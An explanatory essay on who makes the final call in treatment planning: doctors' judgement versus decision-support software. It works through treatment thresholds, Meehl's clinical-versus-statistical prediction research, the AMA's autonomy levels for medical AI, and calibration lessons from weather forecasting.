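# Doctors' Judgement and Algorithmic Advice: Who Makes the Final Call in Treatment Planning

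## What is the final call in treatment planning?

Treatment planning means deciding what to do about a patient's illness, such as which drug to give and at what dose, whether to operate, where to aim radiation, or whether to wait and watch. For most of medicine's history, doctors relied on clinical judgement, informally weighing everything known about a patient to reach a prediction or a choice. Since the 1970s they have also had decision support, software that gives patient-specific advice ranging from a simple alert to a full treatment plan. Some medical software can now start a treatment by itself. Doctors, regulators and researchers disagree about whether a doctor, rather than the software, should always make the final call. They do not always mean the same thing by "the final call", because a treatment decision is made up of smaller decisions that different people or machines can make.

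### The steps of a treatment decision

Suppose that a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. She may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting and can therefore cause dangerous bleeding. Getting from her arrival to a dose of the drug takes eight steps, though in practice they overlap and doctors often loop back:

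1. Gather the facts: her history, her pulse, blood tests, perhaps a scan.
2. Diagnose or, where the facts leave doubt, estimate how probable a clot is.
3. Predict what would happen to her with the drug and without it.
4. Weigh those results by what matters to her.
5. Recommend an option.
6. Obtain her consent.
7. Authorise the treatment, usually by signing a prescription or an order.
8. Carry it out.

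Steps 2 and 3 are forecasts, and better data can improve them. Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*, name three things that even a basic treatment decision requires: the risk from the untreated disease, the expected benefit of treatment, and the nature and likelihood of harm from treatment. If a doctor knew all three exactly, the patient would only have to choose between two prognoses. Nobody knows them exactly for an individual, but step 4 would be hard even if they did. In their example, drugs to prevent nausea after surgery, it is hard to weigh a day of vomiting against a risk of a fatal heart-rhythm disturbance, even a risk of one in 100,000. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not determine how to weigh those outcomes.

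Choosing a treatment is therefore a different job from making a diagnosis. As *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a work on teaching prescribing, observes, a diagnosis does not depend on the patient's preferences, whereas a treatment often does. Treatment also needs monitoring and frequent adjustment. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) counts preferences, values and practical constraints among the basic components of a treatment plan. The study examined ten videos of simulated consultations. In one of the least effective, the doctor fluently explained why treatment was necessary, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects, arranged a follow-up visit and ended the encounter, all without the patient speaking. The consultations were staged, some of them deliberately bad, so they cannot show how often this happens. But the example shows that a doctor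 can reach a prescription with a guess in place of step 4, even when no software is involved.

The eight steps need not all be done by one person. A laboratory machine does part of step 1, a formula can do step 2, and a nurse or a pump may do step 8. The doctor and patient can take steps 4 and 5 together, which is usually called shared decision-making. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients’ and physicians’ perceptions* describes this as a joint decision that combines evidence with personal preferences.

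"The final call" might refer to the recommendation, the sign-off or the patient's consent. Sign-off is a clinician's approval, which is needed before anyone carries out the recommendation. The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Its *Decision making and consent* requires doctors to have the patient's consent "or other valid authority" before they treat. The second phrase covers cases such as an unconscious patient. The GMC also expects doctors to help patients understand, when they discuss treatment, that they may choose to have none.

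Sign-off and consent are both vetoes. The woman with chest pain can refuse the anticoagulant, but she cannot make a doctor prescribe something the doctor thinks useless, and the doctor cannot impose a plan on a competent adult who says no. Because a veto cannot produce a plan, whoever makes the recommendation decides which options reach the people who sign off and consent, and in a busy clinic that may be most of the power over treatment.

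### Kinds of decision support

*Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes decision support as ranging "from simple reminders to complex risk prediction". Different kinds take over different steps. The simplest is the alert, such as a warning that a patient's potassium has reached a critical level. It draws attention to a fact and leaves the other steps to the doctor.

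The Wells score, a risk score, estimates the probability of pulmonary embolism from a patient's signs and symptoms before any scan. This is mechanical prediction, which combines data by a fixed rule or formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer. A dose calculator is used after the doctor has chosen a drug, such as an antibiotic, and works out the amount from the patient's weight and kidney function.

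Radiotherapy planning software does a larger share of the work. A clinician outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, then states the dose the tumour should receive and the limits for each organ. The software searches for the beam directions and intensities that come closest to meeting those aims. If it cannot meet them all, it trades one off against another using priorities that someone entered as numbers, so a version of step 4 is built into the program.

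A large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and reasons in ordinary language, can help with nearly every step of treatment planning at once. Given a patient's record, it can summarise the history, suggest diagnoses, compare treatments and draft a plan with reasons. It can also guess at the patient's values from a few lines in the notes, and someone reading the plan may not notice the guess.

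Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, call "decision support" a misnomer for most data-driven tools, since these give doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its criticism seems to fit software that drafts a treatment plan much better than it fits a Wells score, which provides only a probability and leaves the doctor plenty to decide.

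The first generation of these systems dates from the early 1970s. In Leeds, a group around the surgeon F. T. de Dombal built a program to help diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Horrocks, McCann and colleagues described it in *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (1972), after 2,034 cases. Staff entered coded findings at a terminal in the department, and the computer used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show how probable each diagnosis was. Clinicians decided on treatment. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a later trial of computer-aided diagnosis for the same complaint, with eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients.

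MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, went on to step 5 and recommended antibiotics. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, and the program and a group of Stanford prescribers worked from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. Ten cases is a very small sample, and the raters disagreed among themselves. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters chose penicillin alone, but the other four raters wanted a second drug and marked the program down. Yu and his colleagues left open whether doctors would accept such a program and whether patients would benefit from it.

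Alerts spread instead. *Personalizing Drug Selection Using Advanced Clinical Decision Support* quotes the researcher McDonald, who in 1988 expected electronic records to allow "automatic computer review" that would limit errors and control costs. By 2020, electronic records had become a common channel for computerised advice of all sorts (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*). After ChatGPT brought general-purpose language models to the public in late 2022, doctors could put a case to a machine in ordinary prose.

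### From advice to autonomy

A program's authority depends more on what happens when the doctor does nothing than on how capable the program is. The arrangements below are ordered from least to most machine authority.

| Arrangement | The doctor's part | If the doctor does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Starts the program and answers its questions | No advice appears | A MYCIN consultation |
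| Default the doctor may change | Accepts or edits a choice already on the form | The default goes through with the rest of the order | An order form that opens with a standard dose |
| Sign-off on each case | Approves or rejects the plan | No treatment follows | A radiotherapy plan |
| Review afterwards | Checks each case once treatment has begun | Treatment goes on | Software that changes a drip rate overnight, with a check in the morning |
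| Autonomous system within set limits | Sets the limits and watches the overall results | Treatment goes on within the limits | A pump that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin |

In the first arrangement, the doctor has to ask for the advice. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, opens with a message that the program will advise on therapy for an infection and a request that the doctor answer its questions. Many later tools give advice without being asked, and doctors still often don't follow it. Kappen and colleagues report on a tool that predicted nausea after surgery and recommended preventive drugs. Doctors did not follow its recommendation in 34% of their patients. The percentage doesn't show why. Perhaps the doctors knew something about those patients that the tool did not take into account, or perhaps the tool gave them too little context to tell good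 advice from bad.

An autonomous system is software whose decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case, as in the last two rows of the table. The word has a looser meaning in American medical billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to report their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, which an AMA panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical AI by its output. Assistive software presents relevant data without deriving a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself, and has three levels. At Level I, a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software gives a doctor a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens, for example by sending an alert. At Level III, the software starts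 the action, which continues unless a doctor steps in.

A Level I product counts as "autonomous" for billing, although it can do nothing to a patient without a doctor's sign-off. At Level II, the doctor has to step in to stop an action instead of approving it, so a doctor who misses the alert has in effect said yes. An AMA article on the 2025 codes quotes Richard Frank, a physician who helped write the taxonomy, as expecting autonomous devices to remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". At Level III, that can only mean judging how the software performs over many actions, since the doctor does not approve each one beforehand.

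These categories are increasingly used. In 2021 there was one billing code for an AI service. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 that the panel has accepted since then, in fields that include cardiology, cancer and insulin dosing, though some are not yet in force. In 2026, an open dispute began over how far up the scale software should go if it judges better than doctors do.

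### The treatment threshold

*Rational decision making in medicine* explains how a threshold connects a probability to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to prescribe an anticoagulant. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating, given the benefits and harms. Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced it in 1975.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a sick patient, which is how much better she does with treatment than without it. Let *H* be the harm of treating a healthy patient, which is how much worse someone without the disease does with treatment than without it. Treatment then brings an expected gain of *p* × *B* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The gain is the larger of the two whenever

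*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the right-hand side in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. In two examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near-certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. When doctors can also run a test first, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating immediately.

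Doctors roughly follow the formula. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 people, 39 of them practising doctors. In the cases of suspected pulmonary embolism, they held the probability of a clot at 50% and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the formula implies. Yet a model that added regret and intuition matched their choices better than the formula alone, even though the researchers had told participants the threshold for the basic version of each case. The sample was small and the cases were hypothetical.

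Some invented numbers illustrate the case of the woman with chest pain. If *H* is 1 and *B* is 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Her doctor puts the probability of a clot at 30%, and the software calculates 12%. At 30%, treatment has an expected gain of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the doctor recommends the drug. At 12%, the gain is 0.48 and the loss is 0.88, so the software recommends against it. They disagree about a forecast, and it matters a good deal which forecast is more accurate. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in 1954 whether clinicians or formulas predict more accurately.

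Then the doctor learns that the patient bled badly on a similar drug two years ago, and *H* rises to 3. The threshold becomes 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%. The forecasts of 30% and 12% haven't changed, but both are now below the threshold, so the doctor and the software both advise against treatment.

The same thing can happen without any new medical fact, if she minds bleeding more than most people do. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this with a multiplier on the harm of treatment, and their version moves the threshold even further. The example above simplified matters by keeping *B* at 4, since a patient who has a clot can also bleed from the drug. Suppose the drug prevents 5 units of harm in a patient with a clot and causes 1 unit in everyone who takes it. The net benefit is 4 and the threshold is 20%, as before. For a patient who counts bleeding three times as heavily, the harm from the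 drug is 3 units, the net benefit falls to 2, and the threshold rises to 3/5, or 60%.

Two advisers can agree on the forecast but disagree about what to do. If both put the probability at 30%, an adviser with a threshold of 20% will treat and one with a threshold of 43% will not. Better prediction would not resolve this difference in thresholds. Software that reports only a probability leaves the doctor and the patient to judge *H* and *B*. Software that recommends for or against treatment has a balance of harm and benefit built into it, even if nobody wrote it down, so whoever set that balance made part of the final call before the patient arrived. Setting it is difficult because, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits, and researchers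 have not agreed on the best way to measure it.

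## Do formulas predict better than doctors?

The doctor put the woman's probability of a clot at 30% and the software put it at 12%, though both used much the same facts. Paul Meehl examined this kind of disagreement in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert who thinks over the facts about a person predicts what happens more accurately than a fixed rule that combines the same facts.

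Meehl distinguished gathering data from combining it, and his question is only about combining it. A fact can come from a blood test, an interview or a doctor's impression of how ill someone looks, and either a person or a formula can then combine it with other facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) points out that a formula may include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". So if the formula predicted better, that would not mean that test results are worth more than bedside observation.

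*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a medical study that separates doctors' skill at observing from their skill at combining what they observe. In 1972, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn studied survival with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had long been untreatable. Pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy slide and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings was modestly related to survival, so the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides that their overall ratings failed to capture.

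### The comparisons since 1954

Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared formulas with experts' predictions, and in every one the formula did at least as well. In a 1941 study, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale correctly identified 90% and the hospital's psychiatrists 52%. Of the 139 who did not improve, the scale identified 85% and the psychiatrists 49%. Many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some of them Freudian.

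*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known summary of the later research. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and covers 136 studies of health or human behaviour in which experts and a formula made predictions about the same people. The experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most of the studies they had more. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

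In one count, by Grove and Meehl, formulas predicted better in 64 studies, experts predicted better in 8, and the two roughly tied in 64. Any difference smaller than roughly that between being right 60% of the time and 50% counted as a tie. They hoped the eight exceptions would reveal a kind of prediction at which experts excel, but found nothing the eight had in common. Experience and years of training made little difference. Grove and Meehl also argued that a tie should go to the formula, because a formula is usually cheaper than a case conference.

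A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 67 studies from 56 years of research and calculated 92 effect sizes, or measured differences. In the strictest set of 48, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that 52% of those 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were close and 10% favoured the clinician.

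All 67 of those studies concern mental health practitioners. The 136 studies in the earlier meta-analysis cover medical diagnosis and prognosis, but also parole violations, college grades, pilot training, business failures and football games. The 10% figure is therefore an average across many fields and doesn't measure how much better formulas predict than doctors.

### Medicine on its own

The gap between experts and formulas is much smaller when the experts are doctors with a patient in front of them. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies, covering 13 conditions, that tested doctors' judgement and a statistical rule on the same patients. In 36 of the studies' 46 comparisons, the doctors and the rule missed a similar proportion of cases. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer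 in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms.

Nine of the studies were about pulmonary embolism, the clot suspected in the woman with chest pain. In one, with 7,940 emergency patients, doctors and the Wells score had nearly the same results. Doctors judged 68% of patients to be at low risk, and 3.1% of that group turned out to have a clot. The Wells score classified 69% as low risk, of whom 3.2% had a clot.

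Another study covered 8,138 patients. Doctors rated 67% of them low risk, and 3.0% of that group had a clot. The PERC rule, a checklist that clears a patient only if every warning sign is absent, cleared 24%, and 1.3% of that group had a clot. The checklist was safer but sent far more people for tests. Sanders and colleagues attribute most such differences to doctors and formulas using different cutoffs between "disease" and "no disease", so these figures don't show that either was better at identifying who had a clot.

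Most of the 31 studies have weaknesses. In many of them, researchers worked out the rule's result afterwards, and it is unclear whether they already knew the diagnosis. Knowing it would tend to make the rule look more accurate. But doctors often filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more careful than usual.

These results don't refute Meehl, whose ground rules gave the clinician and the formula the same data. A doctor who has examined the patient has information that the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues discuss a 1989 study in which an intensive-care score, APACHE-II, predicted outcomes less well than a physician who had taken the history, examined the patient and seen the test results. They add that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than such judgements. *A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* cites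 a review of 12 intensive-care studies in which doctors distinguished survivors from non-survivors better than scores did in the first 24 hours. In one of the 12, the doctors did better with patients at very high or very low risk, and the scores did better with the rest.

Sometimes the formula has information that the doctors lack. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, a study from Iran, suggests that one score may have done well because it used laboratory results that the doctors had not seen. The doctors, in turn, knew the patients' medical history and had cues from the bedside. Patients have little reason to care whether an accurate forecast comes from better data or a better way of combining it, but designers of hospital software should care, because a formula can often use the missing facts once somebody records them.

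### Why formulas do well

Formulas consistently use base rates, the frequencies of each outcome among similar people. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients in a group recover and 30 relapse, and that nothing in their records distinguishes those who recover from those who relapse. A rule that always predicts recovery is right 70 times, although it misses every relapse. A forecaster who predicts 70 recoveries and 30 relapses, to match the known proportions, has to choose the patients at random. On average, that forecaster correctly predicts 70% of the 70 recoveries (49) and 30% of the 30 relapses (9), or 58 outcomes in total. This is 12 fewer than the rule gets right, because the forecaster tried to identify relapses without any information that could distinguish them.

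Consistency also helps formulas predict better. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality questionnaires whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that imitated the clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. It weighted the questionnaire results as the clinician did, mistakes included, but it did so the same way every time, which tired or distracted people don't. The advantage is small, though Grove and Meehl report that it has appeared in 15 studies on various tasks.

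Clinicians also give facts the wrong weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that formulas can do well even with crude weights. Putting several signs of a bad outcome on the same scale and adding them up often predicts nearly as well as a formula carefully fitted to past cases, provided that every sign counts in the right direction. This works because the signs tend to occur together. A very sick patient usually has several of them, and so ranks near the top whichever sign is given the most weight.

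Even a crude formula can be useful. In a 1928 parole study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable factor on a list of 21 and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. In the 136 studies, however, formulas with fitted weights did better on average than plain sums.

Even with practice and feedback, the judges in a 1965 study by Goldberg did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four variables equal weight. Goldberg told them immediately whether each diagnosis was right, over 861 trials. Doctors in practice rarely get feedback that good, since many never learn what happened to the patients they sent home.

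Formulas are still not good at predicting in absolute terms. Dawes and colleagues note that the best models of human outcomes mostly reach correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 with what happens, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Much depends on events that nobody could know about at the time. Formulas do better than people under these conditions because they treat the unexplained part as noise, while people tend to read an explanation into it.

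### The terms of the contest

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts Meehl's finding but thinks the rules for comparing formulas with doctors nearly guarantee it. Those rules require a short list of possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and scoring by average performance.

His argument can be followed with the same 100 patients. Let *q* be the proportion who recover, and let *p* be the probability of recovery that a forecaster states for each of them. Suppose that the penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from the truth, where recovery counts as 1 and relapse as 0. The average penalty is then

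*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With *q* at 0.7, a forecaster who says 70% for everyone has an average penalty of 0.21. Saying 50% costs 0.25, and saying 100% costs 0.30. Other scoring methods can favour a different answer, such as "recovery" for everybody when only correct guesses count. In every case, though, the best answer depends only on the scoring method and on how often similar patients recovered, and both of those are statistics. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": the choice of measure has already settled which procedure is best.

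The proof is sound, but it applies only to a formula that uses the true rate for each group of patients. Real formulas have to estimate the rates from past patients, and it isn't obvious which patients count as similar. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough to sort people into 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty. Rates also change as treatments and populations do, and Recht warns that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have become outdated. Researchers still have to test whether a particular formula predicts better than particular doctors.

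Meehl's conditions fit some parts of treatment planning much better than others. Whether a patient will have a clot is a yes-or-no question, but there is no fixed list of options for treating an 80-year-old man who has cancer and heart failure and is terrified of hospitals. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His condition about data excludes less than it did in 1954, since large language models can now process the free text in a patient's record.

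Recht's objection to averages is more debatable. He argues that people affected by a decision care more about the individual than about the average, and that a doctor may consider benefits that the score leaves out. Grove and Meehl answer the first point well with the example of a patient who asks how many people die during an operation and is told that she is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. Most people would find that evasive, because a patient who will have the operation only once still wants the best available odds. But this doesn't answer the second point, because if the score counts only deaths, a formula can score better than a doctor while ignoring pain.

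### The broken leg

Meehl, who favoured formulas, raised what has become the standard argument for letting experts overrule them. Suppose an equation predicts with 84% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would be absurd to stick with 84%. The equation doesn't account for the broken leg because such facts are too rare for anyone to have included them. But there are a great many different rare facts, so together they could affect a sizeable number of patients.

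Grove and Meehl reply that people find too many "broken leg" exceptions to the formula. An expert and a formula can differ in accuracy only in the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and in most studies they don't. People remember the times they would have corrected a mistake and forget the times they would have overruled a correct prediction.

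People have also done worse than a rule in experiments where they knew the rule. Dawes and colleagues describe one in which researchers told participants that a simple rule, based on which player's team finished higher, had picked the winner of a baseball award 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have produced 14 correct answers, but participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less. Goldberg had found much the same with experts in psychiatric diagnosis. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

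Grove and Meehl admitted that the reply also has a gap. An expert may disagree with a formula because of a real broken leg, or because the expert weighed the ordinary facts badly that day. The second kind of disagreement may be much more common, so experts' overall record when they disagree could look poor even if they are usually right about broken legs. In that case, forbidding them to act on broken legs would make their predictions worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They provisionally advised experts to overrule a formula occasionally, but only on clear-cut grounds.

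They also explain why the original example is so convincing. Anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows that it makes an evening out unlikely. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed is harder to verify, and it is less clear what it predicts. Medicine probably offers more clear exceptions like the cast than parole does. If a heart-risk formula gives a man a 95% chance of living another ten years and a biopsy has just shown advanced pancreatic cancer, his doctor should ignore the formula. A feeling that he "looks like a survivor" doesn't justify overriding a formula in the same way. Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", since he wanted even such feelings tested by counting how often they turn out to be right.

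### From a better prediction to a better treatment

In Meehl's contest, the actuary gets the final word on a forecast. Some clinicians object that their job is to change what happens to patients, whereas a formula only predicts it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. That is true, but the choice requires predicting what will happen both with the treatment and without it. A formula fitted to old records predicts outcomes under the care those patients received. Suppose doctors gave a drug only to their sickest patients, and 30% of them died, compared with 10% of the milder cases who went without it. A formula could correctly predict a higher death rate among people who take the drug, even if the drug saves lives.

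The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is also not always the right guide to action. If the doctor's estimate of 30% for the woman with chest pain is exactly right, the most accurate single guess for 100 patients like her is "no clot", which is right 70 times. But 30% is above the 20% treatment threshold that applied before her doctor learned of the earlier bleed, and at that threshold, treating all 100 is better than treating none. Studies that count correct guesses give a missed clot and a false alarm the same weight, which hardly any patient would do.

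Even an accurate diagnostic rule may make no difference that patients would notice. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) covered 27 randomised trials of care with and without such rules. In five trials on sore throats, the rules cut antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. In the one appendicitis trial that counted perforated appendices, the rule did not change how many patients had one. The main outcome in most of the trials was a decision by the doctor, and few trials reported how patients fared.

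## What can doctors learn from weather forecasters?

Weather forecasters had to decide what to do with computer predictions decades before most doctors did. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have stated probabilities of rain since 1965 and have had computer models to consult since the 1960s. Anyone can check a rain forecast against a gauge the next day, so there is a long record of how well forecasters judge probabilities and how much they improve on a good computer prediction. Forecasters also worried early that computers would erode their skills. Their experience is useful to doctors, although doctors, unlike forecasters, try to change the outcomes they predict.

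### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

In *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) tested forecasters on duty at four US weather offices. In Denver, two forecasters gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the coming high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside those ranges 45% and 73% of the time. Two colleagues were instead given ranges of a fixed width and stated how probable each one was. They were overconfident, giving the ranges an average probability of 60% when only 46% contained the temperature. The form of the question may therefore matter, though with two forecasters in each group, the difference could also be due to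 the individuals.

In the same study, many of the rain forecasts from Montana and Seattle were close to the observed frequencies, but others were fairly far off.

Doctors did worse than weather forecasters in a comparable test. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead followed doctors treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they weighed the presence or absence of each symptom sensibly and appeared to use base rates correctly. They seem to have judged fairly well which patients were more likely to have pneumonia, and to have erred mainly in the probabilities they assigned.

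That is the easier kind of error to fix. If a doctor's estimates are consistently too high, someone can look up how often the disease was present when that doctor estimated a 90% chance, and use that figure instead. Weather services make a similar adjustment to their computer models' forecasts, called bias correction.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how costly such errors are. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, the same penalty as in Recht's argument about the 100 patients, and lower is better. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 100 days and it rains on 90 of them. The squared gap is 0.01 on each wet day and 0.81 on each dry one, so the score is

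0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.81 = 0.09.

Now suppose a doctor says 90% for 100 patients and only 15 have pneumonia. The score is

0.15 × 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.81 = 0.69.

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25, which is better than this doctor's 0.69. Poor calibration accounts for (0.90 − 0.15)², or about 0.56, of the doctor's score. The other 0.13 would have remained even if the doctor had correctly said 15% each time, because nobody knew which 15 patients were ill.

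A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). A second forecaster says 5% on 80 days, 4 of which are wet, and 80% on the other 20, 16 of which are wet. She is equally well calibrated, but she scores 0.07, and her forecasts are more useful because they help people decide which days to take a coat.

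### Why forecasters are better calibrated

Forecasters get quick, unambiguous feedback several times a week. Doctors rarely get such feedback, and most never write down a probability that anyone could check.

The US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast errors every year. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's 2025 forecasts with a baseline that uses only a storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. Official forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position two days ahead were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, compared with 190.6 for the baseline. That is a 72% reduction in error, which the centre calls the forecast's skill. Its staff also reported that they had narrowly missed a government target of 52 nautical miles.

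Doctors may also overestimate the probability of a disease because they fear missing it more than they fear a false alarm. That fear is reasonable, but the treatment threshold already allows for the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated, so a doctor who also raises the probability counts that harm twice. Suppose the woman with chest pain has a 12% chance of a clot and her doctor calls it 30% to be safe. If the threshold is 20%, she gets an anticoagulant even though, by the doctor's own weighing of benefit and harm, she would be better off without it.

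Fear can't be the whole explanation, because hurricane forecasters also have plenty to fear from a miss. They use judgement to estimate the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 of these Atlantic forecasts from 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, and where they were off, they were mostly too low. Perhaps people exaggerate less when they know that their accuracy will be published.

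Even experienced forecasters can misunderstand what a probability refers to. In St. Louis, Murphy and Winkler asked 14 of them for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, and should usually be higher than all five. In 89% of the 770 forecasts, the forecasters gave the area the same probability as the gauge where they thought rain was most likely, and in another 8% they gave it a lower one. "A 30% chance of a clot" can cause the same confusion, since it could mean any clot or only one large enough to need treatment.

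### What forecasters add to computer guidance

Murphy and Winkler also ran an early experiment on how experts take a computer's advice. Fifteen forecasters in Montana and Seattle estimated the chance of rain using everything except the official computer guidance, then looked at the guidance and revised their estimates. On average they moved only about 20% of the way towards it, and their accuracy hardly changed. The guidance was slightly more accurate than the forecasters in Montana and slightly less accurate in Seattle. The experiment may have understated the guidance's influence, because the forecasters had to make up their minds before seeing it.

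If the doctor treating the woman with chest pain behaved the same way, the software's estimate of 12% would move the doctor's from 30% to 26.4%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so the software would not change her treatment. The doctor would have to move more than halfway toward the software's estimate before the decision changed.

Computer guidance has improved greatly since then. The best evidence on whether people still improve on it comes from the Weather Prediction Center, a US national forecasting office. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined two decades of the center's forecasts of heavy rain, meaning at least an inch in 24 hours. For the first day ahead, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than the two main American models. One of those models, at its rate of improvement, would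 have needed about 13 more years to catch up. The forecasters' advantage over the stronger European model was 5% to 15%.

The forecasters had no advantage over the best automated forecast. That forecast came from an ensemble, a collection of predictions from different models and starting conditions, which software had combined and corrected for its usual errors. The ensemble and the forecasters were about equally good at predicting rain, even extreme rain of three inches or more. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, another corrected ensemble was more accurate than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim human forecasters were superior, and found it hard to imagine people making forecasts more accurate in future.

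The forecasters' apparent value therefore depended on which model they were compared with. They looked indispensable beside a mediocre model but added nothing measurable when compared with the best one. This is a reason for caution about any study in which doctors improve on an algorithm's advice, because the algorithm may have been a poor one.

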